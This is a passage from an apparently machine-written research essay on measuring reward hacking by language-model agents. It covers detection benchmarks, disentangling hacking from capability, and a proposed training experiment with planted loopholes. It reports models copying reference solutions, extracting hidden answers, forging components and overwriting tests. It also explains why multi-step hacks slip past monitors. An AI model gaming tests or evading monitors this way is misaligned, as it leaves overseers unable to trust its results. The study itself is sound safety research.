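An experimenter can insert known hacks into honest transcripts to measure sensitivity at each length. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, inserted hacks this way to build HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges can find hacks in long machine-learning research sessions. They took real runs, used a language model to insert commands that carried out a hack, and updated any later output those commands would have changed. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the disagreements.

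HackBench contains 128 runs with inserted hacks and 41 with natural ones. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is part of a hack. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of hacking commands that the judge found with the share of the commands it flagged that were hacks. Judges had to name the exact commands, which is harder than saying whether a run contains a hack, so the score doesn't mean that the judge missed a third of the hacked runs.

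All 169 runs in HackBench contain a hack, so the benchmark can't be used to measure false alarms on clean runs. A study of transcript length would need to give the judge each transcript without the inserted hack as well. It would also need to place the same kinds of hack at the beginning, middle and end of both short and long transcripts. Otherwise, a fall in sensitivity might only mean that the long transcripts contained subtler hacks.

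Inserted hacks may not resemble natural ones closely enough. Li and colleagues left the agent's original commands in place, so the agent carries on as if the hack had never happened. A real agent might build on its hack or try to justify it, and either could make detection easier or harder. Auditing a random sample of unflagged runs helps check for this problem, and the sample should include runs of every length.

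That audit has to be fairly large. Suppose the detector leaves 160 of 200 long runs unflagged, and auditors read 60 of them and find no hacks. They can say with 95% confidence only that hacks make up less than about 5% of the unflagged runs, so as many as eight could remain.

Reading that many runs is slow. The median HackBench transcript has more than a million characters, which would take about 12 hours to read at 250 words a minute if it were ordinary prose. Auditors also need to know the subject. Li and colleagues describe a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which METR saw agents stop training the moment they reached the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate such brittle gains from legitimate improvements.

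Experts can disagree too, so at least two should read some of the same runs without seeing the detector's labels or each other's. The report should give sensitivity and specificity for each length and each group of agents, along with the number of transcripts behind each figure, because a single accuracy figure for all runs can't be used to correct the trend.

### Why multi-step hacks are easiest to miss

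A judge can recognise a hard-coded answer from a few lines of code. In the two-step triangle hack, neither step looks so clearly wrong. The judge has to notice that the tests are too narrow and connect this to the function that always returns True, which may come hundreds of commands later. Li and colleagues observe that each action in the hacks found in research sessions looks like ordinary progress on its own. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, an extreme case, the monitor almost never noticed that the tone of the summaries conveyed nationality.

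Dividing a transcript into parts makes the problem worse. To find natural hacks for HackBench, Li and colleagues had a model screen each transcript in eight chunks, because that method had found the most hacks in a pilot study. If a hack has two steps and each is equally likely to fall in any chunk, both fall in the same chunk only an eighth of the time. A judge that reads each chunk separately would usually see only one step at a time, so natural hacks collected this way may include too few multi-step ones.

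Selecting suspicious passages for a judge has a similar weakness, because the selector may have no reason to keep the first step. Quan and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a hacked transcript higher than a clean one. Qwen Flash did so 97.7% of the time with full transcripts, 95.8% with excerpts it chose itself, and 87.9% with excerpts chosen by the weaker GPT-5 Nano.

These misses affect the comparison that could decide between the distinct-danger and ordinary-hacks views. Suppose a detector catches 80% of single-step hacks and 30% of multi-step hacks. With a short optimisation horizon, agents commit single-step hacks in 10% of runs and no multi-step hacks. With a long horizon, they commit single-step hacks in 10% of runs and multi-step hacks in another 10%. The detected rate rises from 8% to 11%, although the true rate has doubled. Multi-step hacks make up 27% of detected hacks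 but half of all hacks. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the detector's sensitivity separately for each kind of hack as well as for each length.

Checks on the outcome are less vulnerable because they don't depend on recognising the steps. A hidden test can expose the fake triangle function however long ago the agent wrote its easy tests, just as the nationality swap exposed the loan agents. An experimenter can use such checks to find suspicious runs, rule out honest mistakes, and then read the transcripts to see which steps each hack needed. Reading is easier then because the reviewer already knows what went wrong and can trace it back to its cause.

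## Telling a rise in hacking from a rise in capability

Even a perfect detector can't show why one model hacks more than another, because greater capability can raise or lower a model's hack rate. A stronger model usually gets longer tasks and finds more exploits, but it can also more often complete a task without them.

Suppose every model cheats whenever it is stuck and has found an exploit. A weak model gets stuck on 80% of tasks and finds an exploit in 10% of those cases, so it hacks in 8% of attempts. A better model gets stuck on 50% and finds an exploit in 40% of those cases, so it hacks in 20%. The best model gets stuck on only 10% and finds an exploit in 80% of those cases, so it hacks in 8% again. The hack rate rises and then falls, although all three models are equally willing to cheat. Weaker models could therefore have larger gaps in *SpecBench*, or a newer model a higher hack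 rate, without being more inclined to hack.

### One curve for success and one for hacks

METR's 50% time horizon offers a way to put capability and hacking on the same axis. To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that took between a second and 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve for each model:

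$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the model's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With logarithms to base 2, a ratio of five means $\beta$ is about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

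An experimenter can fit the same kind of logistic curve to hacks, with the hack rate rising as tasks get longer. Many models hack less than half the time at every length tested, so their 50% point would lie far outside the data. The length at which the hack rate reaches 10% is easier to estimate. Fitting honest successes, hacks and honest failures together in a multinomial regression also helps, because separate curves could add up to more than 100%. A rising logistic curve may overestimate hacking on very long tasks, because it approaches 100% even though an agent that is completely lost may fail to find an exploit.

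With two curves per model, we can say precisely whether hacking is rising faster than capability. If the time horizon and the 10% hack length both grow from one hour to five, hacking has only kept pace with capability. If the 10% hack length grows to just two hours, hacking has risen faster than capability, because the newer model has begun to cheat on tasks well within the length it can complete honestly.

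This comparison relies on human time as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The hacking rate might also look flat between 2 and 30 minutes, even if agents cheat more on harder tasks. Comparing models at equal observed success rates avoids this problem.

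### A hack rate that doubles without any change in behaviour

In the invented figures below, model A has a time horizon of one hour and model B has one of five hours. Each makes 300 attempts, but the developer gives B longer tasks.

| Task length | A: honest success | A: hacks | B: honest success | B: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 8 of 200 (4%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1 hour | 50% | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80% | 2 of 50 (4%) |
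| 5 hours | Not tested | Not tested | 50% | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| 25 hours | Not tested | Not tested | 20% | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| All tasks | | 18 of 300 (6%) | | 36 of 300 (12%) |

The overall hack rate doubles from A to B. But at equal rates of honest success, the two models hack equally often, in 4% of attempts when honest success is 80% and in 10% when it is 50%. On the one-hour tasks that both attempted, B hacks less than half as often as A. All these figures follow from both models hacking in a fifth of the attempts that don't succeed honestly.

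The 12% is a concern for anyone responsible for all of B's work, but the matched rates are the right measure of whether training made B more inclined to cheat, and they show no sign that it did.

However, matching models in this way changes the length of the task. If B's five-hour tasks take five times as many steps as A's one-hour tasks, the exposure model predicts that a 10% hacking rate would rise to 41%. If the rate stayed at 10% instead, the chance of a hack per step would have dropped by about four fifths. An experimenter who wants to hold both difficulty and length fixed needs models that succeed equally often on the same tasks.

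### Equal models on the same tasks

Such pairs are hard to find, although the related DeepSeek models in Thaman's benchmark come close. If one model in such a pair hacks more often than the other, capability does not explain the difference.

Matching models by honest success rate can go wrong, though, because hacks replace some honest successes. Suppose two models could each solve 60% of a set of tasks, but one cheats on a random fifth of the tasks without first trying to solve them. Its honest success rate drops to 48%, so an experimenter who matches on that rate will pair it with a weaker model. The experimenter can avoid this error by measuring honest success on a copy of each task with the known exploits closed, and using the original only to count hacks.

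Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, are more alike than any two released models because they share an architecture and pretraining data. An experimenter can run each checkpoint on both the sealed and the open tasks. If the hack rate on the open tasks rises between two checkpoints while success on the sealed tasks stays flat, hacking has grown faster than capability. If both rise, the experimenter has to compare the increase in hack rate with the hack rates of other models at the same levels of sealed success.

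A keyword count can track hacks through training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on coding tasks whose files still contained the future commits that fixed the bug. The report tracks the model's attempts to find these commits by checking its transcripts for telltale commands, such as one that lists a project's entire history. This method is quick enough to run on every checkpoint, but it has the same weaknesses as other rules applied to logs.

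### Attempts that would otherwise fail

Another approach is to measure how often an agent hacks when it couldn't have succeeded otherwise. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as a hack only if it earns the reward with the loophole in place and fails once the loophole is removed. In one experiment, maths problems came with a hint that gave away the answer. Replacing the hint with a wrong one revealed which models had learned to copy the hinted answer.

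A long agent run is harder to replay, because the agent would take a different path once the exploit was closed. An experimenter can instead estimate the sealed success rate $s$ from repeated runs. If agents hack only when they would otherwise fail, dividing the hack rate $h$ by $1-s$ gives the share of would-be failures in which they hack. In the example above, that share is 20% for both models at every task length. If it rose from one model to the next, hacking would be growing faster than capability.

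But agents also cheat on tasks they can do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which revises SWE-Bench Pro, reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them. It therefore didn't need to copy on about two thirds of these tasks, and perhaps more, since it may have failed some of the other 114 by chance.

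The simple formula can give a share above 100% when an agent hacks tasks it could have solved itself. Suppose an agent copies solutions on 55 of 100 tasks but could have solved 80 of the 100 itself. Dividing 55 by the 20 tasks it would have failed gives 275%. If only 15 of the copied solutions were for those 20 tasks, the correct share is 75%. The experimenter therefore has to use the sealed version to check whether the agent could have solved each hacked task.

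None of these comparisons accounts for stronger models also being better at carrying out an exploit, but a three-way test can. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports results for four Qwen models on SWE-Bench Pro with the future commits available, with added instructions that pointed the models to the history, and with the future commits removed. The instructions raised all four models' scores, so each model could gain more from the leaked commits than it did without the instructions.

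The paper uses these conditions to document the leak, but they could also separate skill from inclination:

$$\text{share of the leak used} = \frac{\text{ordinary score} - \text{sealed score}}{\text{instructed score} - \text{sealed score}}$$

Suppose a model scores 40% with the leak sealed, 44% under ordinary conditions and 60% when instructed to exploit the leak. Its ordinary gain of 4 points is a fifth of the 20 points the leak offers. If its successor scores 55%, 61% and 85%, the gain from cheating grows to 6 points, but that is still a fifth of the 30 points available. The successor is better at exploiting the leak but no more inclined to do so. The instructions might also help with honest work, so this measure suits leaks that are useful only for the answer they reveal.

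### When hacks distort the capability measure

All of these comparisons need a measure of capability, and that measure can depend on how the evaluator scores hacks. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's time-horizon tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic agent set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

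The resulting time horizon depends on what happens to those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart because they count cheats differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four cheats and three honest failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6, those rates imply time horizons of about 3, 8 and 21 hours.

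Counting cheats as failures tends to understate what a model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them assumes the model would otherwise have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats when stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the upper limit was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

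The choice can also determine whether hacking appears to have risen faster than capability. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Since METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model, it would be hacking more than a model of similar capability. At 270 hours, no measured model has similar capability, so the comparison is impossible. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so even models well matched on capability would need to be compared using the same prompts.

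### Stronger agents and more exploits

Researchers linked reward hacking to capability before language-model agents became common. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed reward functions in four simulated environments: traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In the main experiments, they varied only the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

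For five of the nine rewards, stronger agents did worse on the designers' real objective, and in four of those the decline was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small neural networks merged the cars, slightly slowing the others. Above a certain network size, agents stopped the cars on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stranded.

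An abrupt change like this can mislead anyone who corrects for capability with a smooth curve. Two agents with the same environment and reward may behave very differently if their skill levels, though close, fall on either side of the threshold. The stronger one will then seem to hack far more than its capability predicts.

The other four rewards showed no such decline. In the Atari game, one reward encouraged the plane to survive for a long time without shooting. Larger agents flew better, lived longer and scored more points in the real game. Greater capability alone did not produce hacking there, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

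More recently, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of language models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in eight settings. In one, a sales agent has to log confirmed sales but can reach its quota only by recording an invalid one. In another, a data-entry agent finds that one task file is empty, and inventing an answer that passes the format check counts as a hack.

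The later model hacked more than the earlier one in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings.

In four of the eight settings, including the two above, models can't reach the target honestly, so a change in how much they need the exploit can't explain a rise in hacking there. Greater skill could explain part of the rise. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that need little skill so that weak models could attempt them, but some of the earlier models still made too little progress on data entry to hack. The rest of the rise may come from a stronger inclination to hack. Since reasoning training changes many things besides the optimisation horizon, the result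 doesn't favour the distinct-danger view over the ordinary-hacks view.

They also varied how much six models reasoned before acting, without changing the models' weights. All six hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. With more effort, for example, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. Extra reasoning therefore had a weaker and less consistent effect than reasoning training did. They leave to future work whether hacking grows smoothly during that training or jumps at certain points, which could be tested by comparing checkpoints.

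### Easier problems and fewer hacks

If agents hack more when they can't solve problems honestly, giving the same model easier problems should reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues tested this with the small coding model that could overwrite the function running its tests. They built three training sets of equal size on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 training steps later on the easiest set.

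As with partial credit, GRPO gives a hack a smaller advantage when more of the other attempts also earn reward. If one of 16 attempts hacks and three others pass honestly for the same reward, as would be typical on the hardest set, the hack's advantage is 1.7. If eight others pass honestly, its advantage is 0.9, so each update reinforces the hack about half as much and also reinforces eight honest solutions instead of three.

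The difference in final outcomes, ten runs against six, is suggestive but could have arisen by chance (a two-sided Fisher exact test gives p = 0.09). The statistical evidence for the later start is stronger, but the definition of hacking may exaggerate the delay. Wong and colleagues classify a model as hacking once its hacked responses outnumber its correct ones. On easier problems the model produces more correct responses, so it needs more hacks to meet this definition. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set made little difference, which suggests that the easier problems did more than postpone the hacking.

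This experiment varies difficulty while keeping the starting model, the loophole and task length the same. Models usually solve longer tasks honestly less often, so training on them could increase hacking through difficulty alone, which would fit the ordinary-hacks view. A comparison of optimisation horizons should therefore start with problems that the model solves equally often in both groups. The evidence comes from a single model, and difficulty may affect multi-step hacks differently.

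### Strict and standard harnesses

Running successive models with and without access to known answers can also show how hacking changes as models improve. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an undated post by Jain, describes how Cursor did this on two benchmarks built from past changes to public software. The figures are from Cursor itself, a vendor that also develops its own model. The standard harness (the software that runs the evaluation) gave models access to the project's history and the internet. The strict harness removed the history and blocked the internet except for approved software packages.

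On SWE-bench Multilingual, the standard score rose from 76.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, both at maximum reasoning effort. The strict score rose only from 76.1% to 82.0%, so less than half of the apparent improvement remained under strict scoring. Jain concludes that hacking is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models.

Greater capability can't be the whole explanation, because Cursor's results include models with similar strict scores. The table shows five of them.

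| Model and reasoning effort | Strict score | Standard score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.06% | 76.33% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium | 75.72% | 77.33% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 74.36% | 79.51% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 75.20% | 79.00% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 74.40% | 77.80% | 3.4 |

Among the Claude models, the gap grows with each generation while honest success stays about the same, as we would expect if hacking were rising faster than capability. The GPT models show no such growth. The comparison is imperfect because the Claude models ran at different effort levels, and a model told to spend little effort may be more likely to look up an answer than to work it out. The post also gives no confidence intervals.

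The gap can also be much smaller than the hack rate. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness, from 87.1% to 73.0%. So the model needed roughly a quarter of the fixes it retrieved, close to the third that Dan and colleagues' figures imply. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate research, such as reading documentation online.

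On the revised SWE-Bench Pro, the newer Claude Opus 5 looked for answers much less often. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those. With the network closed, it solved 99.4% of the tasks. A model that can solve almost every task has little need to copy, but the tasks had also changed. Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 141 tasks, mainly because the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. Looking up the fix may have been the only reliable way to pass such tasks.

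Blocking one exploit can also lead agents to another. When agents could not download a software component, some forged one. These runs passed when the grader ran in the agent's workspace but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the agent's changes to a clean copy. A strict harness without the clean-copy check would have counted the forgeries as honest successes.

Even the revised benchmark allows cheating within the submitted code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found hacks that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One hack replaced a program for rewriting database queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The audit does not show that the tested models used such hacks, but because they could have, a strict score is best read as an upper limit on honest success.

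## A combined experiment that could decide between the two views

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, Shen and colleagues the step limit, and Wong and colleagues the reward for partial success. They used different models and tasks, so their results can't be combined. A single experiment could vary horizon, episode length and reward timing separately, and count single-step and multi-step hacks in every condition. Nobody is known to have run the design proposed below, but most of its parts come from published work.

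### One puzzle, two loopholes

The task is based on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a coding environment with one file for the answer and another for the test. A model can find a correct expression, or it can edit the files so that a wrong one passes. Software can check the arithmetic exactly, so Khalifa and colleagues counted a hack whenever a wrong answer passed the test.

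The proposed version extends Countdown-Code from a single turn to 20 steps. At step 3, the agent fills in a settings file for the checker. Steps 4 to 14 are routine filing unrelated to the puzzle. At step 15, the agent sees the puzzle and submits an expression, and the last five steps are routine again.

Half of the episodes have a single-step loophole. At step 15 the agent can submit its own test file along with its answer, and a test that always reports success will pass any answer. In the other half, the agent can't change the test, but the checker has a practice mode that accepts any answer labelled as practice. The instructions forbid this mode for scored puzzles. To get a wrong answer accepted, the agent has to both switch on practice mode at step 3 and add the label at step 15.

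The two loopholes need separate episodes because an agent that could cheat in one step would have no reason to learn the two-step hack.

All the honest work happens at step 15, so short-horizon training can teach it just as well as long-horizon training. The design therefore doesn't need MONA's approval reward, and the feedback is the same for both horizons.

### Eight training conditions

The table lists every combination of two horizons, two episode lengths and two reward times. The longer episodes have 20 extra routine steps at the start, before the settings file appears.

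| Arm | Optimisation horizon | Episode length | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 steps | 20 steps | With the answer |
| 2 | 6 steps | 20 steps | 4 steps later |
| 3 | 6 steps | 40 steps | With the answer |
| 4 | 6 steps | 40 steps | 4 steps later |
| 5 | 40 steps | 20 steps | With the answer |
| 6 | 40 steps | 20 steps | 4 steps later |
| 7 | 40 steps | 40 steps | With the answer |
| 8 | 40 steps | 40 steps | 4 steps later |

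A six-step horizon is long enough to connect the answer to its reward, even when the reward is late. It is too short to include the settings file, which the agent fills in 12 or 16 steps before the reward. A 40-step horizon includes both the answer and the settings file. All eight arms use the same puzzles, and each episode contains one loophole, so the difficulty of solving the puzzles honestly and the number of opportunities to cheat stay fixed.

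Standard GRPO, which credits every step equally, would not work here. The experiment needs a version that compares attempts at the same puzzle one step at a time. For attempt $i$ at step $t$, the credit is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{G_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad G_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{t+M-1} r_{i,k}$$

where $M$ is the horizon, $r_{i,k}$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $G$ across the group. When every attempt has the same $G$, the credit is zero. With $M$ at 6, that is always the case at step 3, so training neither encourages nor discourages practice mode. Updates should skip the routine steps in all arms.

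After training, each agent attempts new puzzles in five versions. The first is the same as in training. The second closes both loopholes, to check that the two horizons produced equally capable agents. The third has harder puzzles, and the fourth has four puzzles in a row, each with its own loophole. The third and fourth versions show how difficulty and exposure affect an agent that is no longer learning. For example, an agent that hacks 5% of single puzzles should hack at least once in 19% of the four-puzzle episodes if exposure is all that matters.

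The fifth version has a two-step loophole that never appeared in training, such as saving a false answer key early on and later directing the checker to it. This version matters because a difference on an unfamiliar loophole would not follow closely from the training method, whereas a difference on the practice-mode loophole would, as it did in Camera Dropbox.

### From pilot to analysis

The pilot must show that the model can discover both hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes trying single-turn and multi-turn training, different mixes of exploits and different settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack.

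A two-step hack is even harder to discover. If the starting model makes each of the two moves 2% of the time, independently, and half of the 256 attempts in each training step contain this loophole, the model completes the hack about once every 20 training steps.

Seeding a model with examples of hacks before reinforcement learning can speed this up. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain hacks. After reinforcement learning, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of attempts, although it had not learned to hack without the examples. The proposed experiment could seed this model with a small, equal share of each hack, then start all eight arms from the same seeded copy.

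The analysis must allow for a side effect of seeding. If the seeded model switches on practice mode in 5% of episodes, an agent trained with a six-step horizon can learn to add the label in those episodes. It could then complete the two-step hack up to 5% of the time, even though training never rewarded the first step.

Before the main runs, the team should also search for unplanned loopholes, since these would change the number of opportunities to hack. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes using a "hack agent" to probe training environments. The developers closed each leak the agent found and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit.

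The team then publishes its decision rule, checks its detector on known hacks and trains the agents, saving checkpoints to see when each hack becomes common. The analysis begins with a test from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that compares two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a difference between them, it is faulty. The team also replaces each half of the hack in turn, as in the loan experiment, to confirm that the agent needed both.

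### Testbeds available in 2026

Countdown-Code is the best starting point because it has an exact measure of success and known hack rates for several models. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that its hacks are overt and happen within one turn, so the proposal has to add the settings file and the routine steps.

Wong and colleagues have released three environments, with ten training runs in each. One is the coding environment. The second is a medical chat in which the model can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and the third is a biography task in which it can earn reward by inventing facts. In all three, one small model gives a single response.

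*SimHack* (2026) could help estimate how much training runs differ. It records training under 31 settings on a loophole that lets models overwrite tests, and training with ten random seeds per model on a loophole that rewards hard-coded answers. Neither hack needs two steps, and the data set had yet to be released. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) covers four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It uses a leaky checker for the reward and a strict one only for auditing. Its models learn about the test environment from the prompt or from documents used in earlier training, so they don't have to discover the loopholes unaided.

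*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) is closer to the many-turn training the proposal needs. It trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as an agent in hackable coding environments and repeated the training to see how much the results varied. But it compared kinds of character training, so it doesn't show the effect of the horizon.

Heath's gridworld version of Camera Dropbox lets the experimenter set the horizon and includes a harder variant with more boxes and a longer step limit. An experimenter could use it to measure hacking at dozens of horizons with little compute, but it contains no language model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides six toy environments that a language model with 135 million parameters can learn to hack, which could be used to test the training code.

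### How many attempts

The number of attempts depends on how small a difference the experiment needs to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for comparing two models. For two hack rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ measured on independent attempts, it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts in each group. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Telling 2% from 6% takes about 370 attempts per group. Smaller samples can miss a good deal, since even an agent with no hacks in 200 attempts could have a true rate of 1.8%.

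Thaman reports that leading models cost $5 to $50 per episode. At that rate, two groups of 370 episodes would cost $3,700 to $37,000, and eight groups would cost about $15,000 to $148,000. Outsiders can't retrain these models, so they could compare episode lengths or task difficulty but not optimisation horizons.

### Why training runs are the real sample

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If one trained agent makes all 370 attempts, they show how that agent behaves but are weak evidence of what the same training would produce next time. When Wong and colleagues trained on easy problems, six of ten runs ended in hacking. An experimenter with only one run would have seen only one of the two outcomes, and 1,000 extra attempts by that agent would not have revealed that runs differ.

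Clustered standard errors account for this by treating a run's attempts as correlated, like the repeated Wordle games. Miller's formula adds a term for each pair of attempts in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score of attempt $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall mean. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the naive one. Achieving the precision implied by the naive error would have taken about nine times as much data.

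The loss can be far greater for training runs. Ten runs with 100 attempts each give 1,000 attempts, but if attempts within a run have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 20 independent attempts. Even at a correlation of 0.05, ten runs cannot give the equivalent of more than 200, however many attempts each agent makes, so reaching 370 would take more runs.

Attempts at the same puzzle also form a cluster, because they share its difficulty. In an example by Miller, repeating the same questions can remove at most two thirds of the variance. New Countdown puzzles take almost no effort to generate, so each agent should attempt many puzzles once instead of a few puzzles many times.

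Using the same puzzles and random seeds in every arm also helps, because the analysis can then compare matched pairs. If scores in two arms have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the variances it assumes imply a half.)

Later work suggests that many evaluations still ignore these problems. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical standard errors were 40% to 60% too small. An experimenter who used them to choose a sample size would need roughly three to six times as much data as planned. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered standard errors and power calculations. Clustered errors can also be too small when there are only ten clusters, so it is safer to shuffle the horizon labels among whole runs many times and count how often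 the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

The proposed experiment therefore has ten runs in each arm, 80 in total. Ten runs are too few to compare single arms unless the difference is at least as large as hacking in none of the runs in one arm and five in the other (p = 0.03). But each horizon appears in four arms, so the main comparison has 40 runs on each side. If 10% of runs end in hacking with the short horizon and 40% with the long one, about 29 runs per side would be enough.

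Manifund's funding page for Wong's earlier work on the coding environment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, lists $7,909 in compute costs for the whole project. Runs with a larger model and 20 to 40 steps per episode would cost more. Assuming $200 per run, 80 runs would cost $16,000, about the same as the cheapest eight-group study of a leading model.

### The decision rule

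The rule compares the 40-step horizon with the 6-step horizon, averaged over the other conditions. In the table, the two-step gap is the difference in hack rates between these horizons on puzzles with the practice-mode loophole, and the single-step gap is the same difference on puzzles where the agent can replace the test. Honest success is measured on the puzzles with both loopholes closed.

| Result | Conclusion |
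|---|---|
| The two-step gap is at least 20 percentage points, its 95% interval excludes zero, and it is clearly larger than the single-step gap; honest success differs by less than 5 points | Supports a distinct risk from training for distant reward |
| The same pattern also appears on the unfamiliar two-step loophole | Supports a distinct risk that extends beyond the hacks rewarded in training |
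| Two-step hacks occur with both horizons, the intervals for both gaps lie within 20 points of zero, honest success differs by less than 5 points, and agents hack more on harder puzzles or when they have more opportunities | Supports exposure and difficulty alone |
| Both gaps are large and similar in size, with equal honest success | Open: long-horizon training increases hacking, but not one distinct kind |
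| Two-step hacks stay near zero in every arm, honest success differs by 5 points or more, or the result fits none of the other rows | Open |

The 20-point limit reflects what 80 runs can measure. Even with this limit, showing that there is no gap is harder than detecting a large one. If half the runs at each horizon end in hacking, the interval extends about 22 points on either side of the estimate, and the result is inconclusive. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take almost 200 runs per horizon.

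The conclusion may apply only to some episode lengths and reward timings. For example, if the two-step gap appears only when the reward is late, the experiment supports a distinct risk only for delayed rewards. Under both views, longer episodes alone should not cause much more hacking, because the number of opportunities is fixed. If hacking rises anyway, a likely cause is the longer conversation, which may make the agent follow its instructions less reliably.

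### Planted exploits may not resemble natural ones

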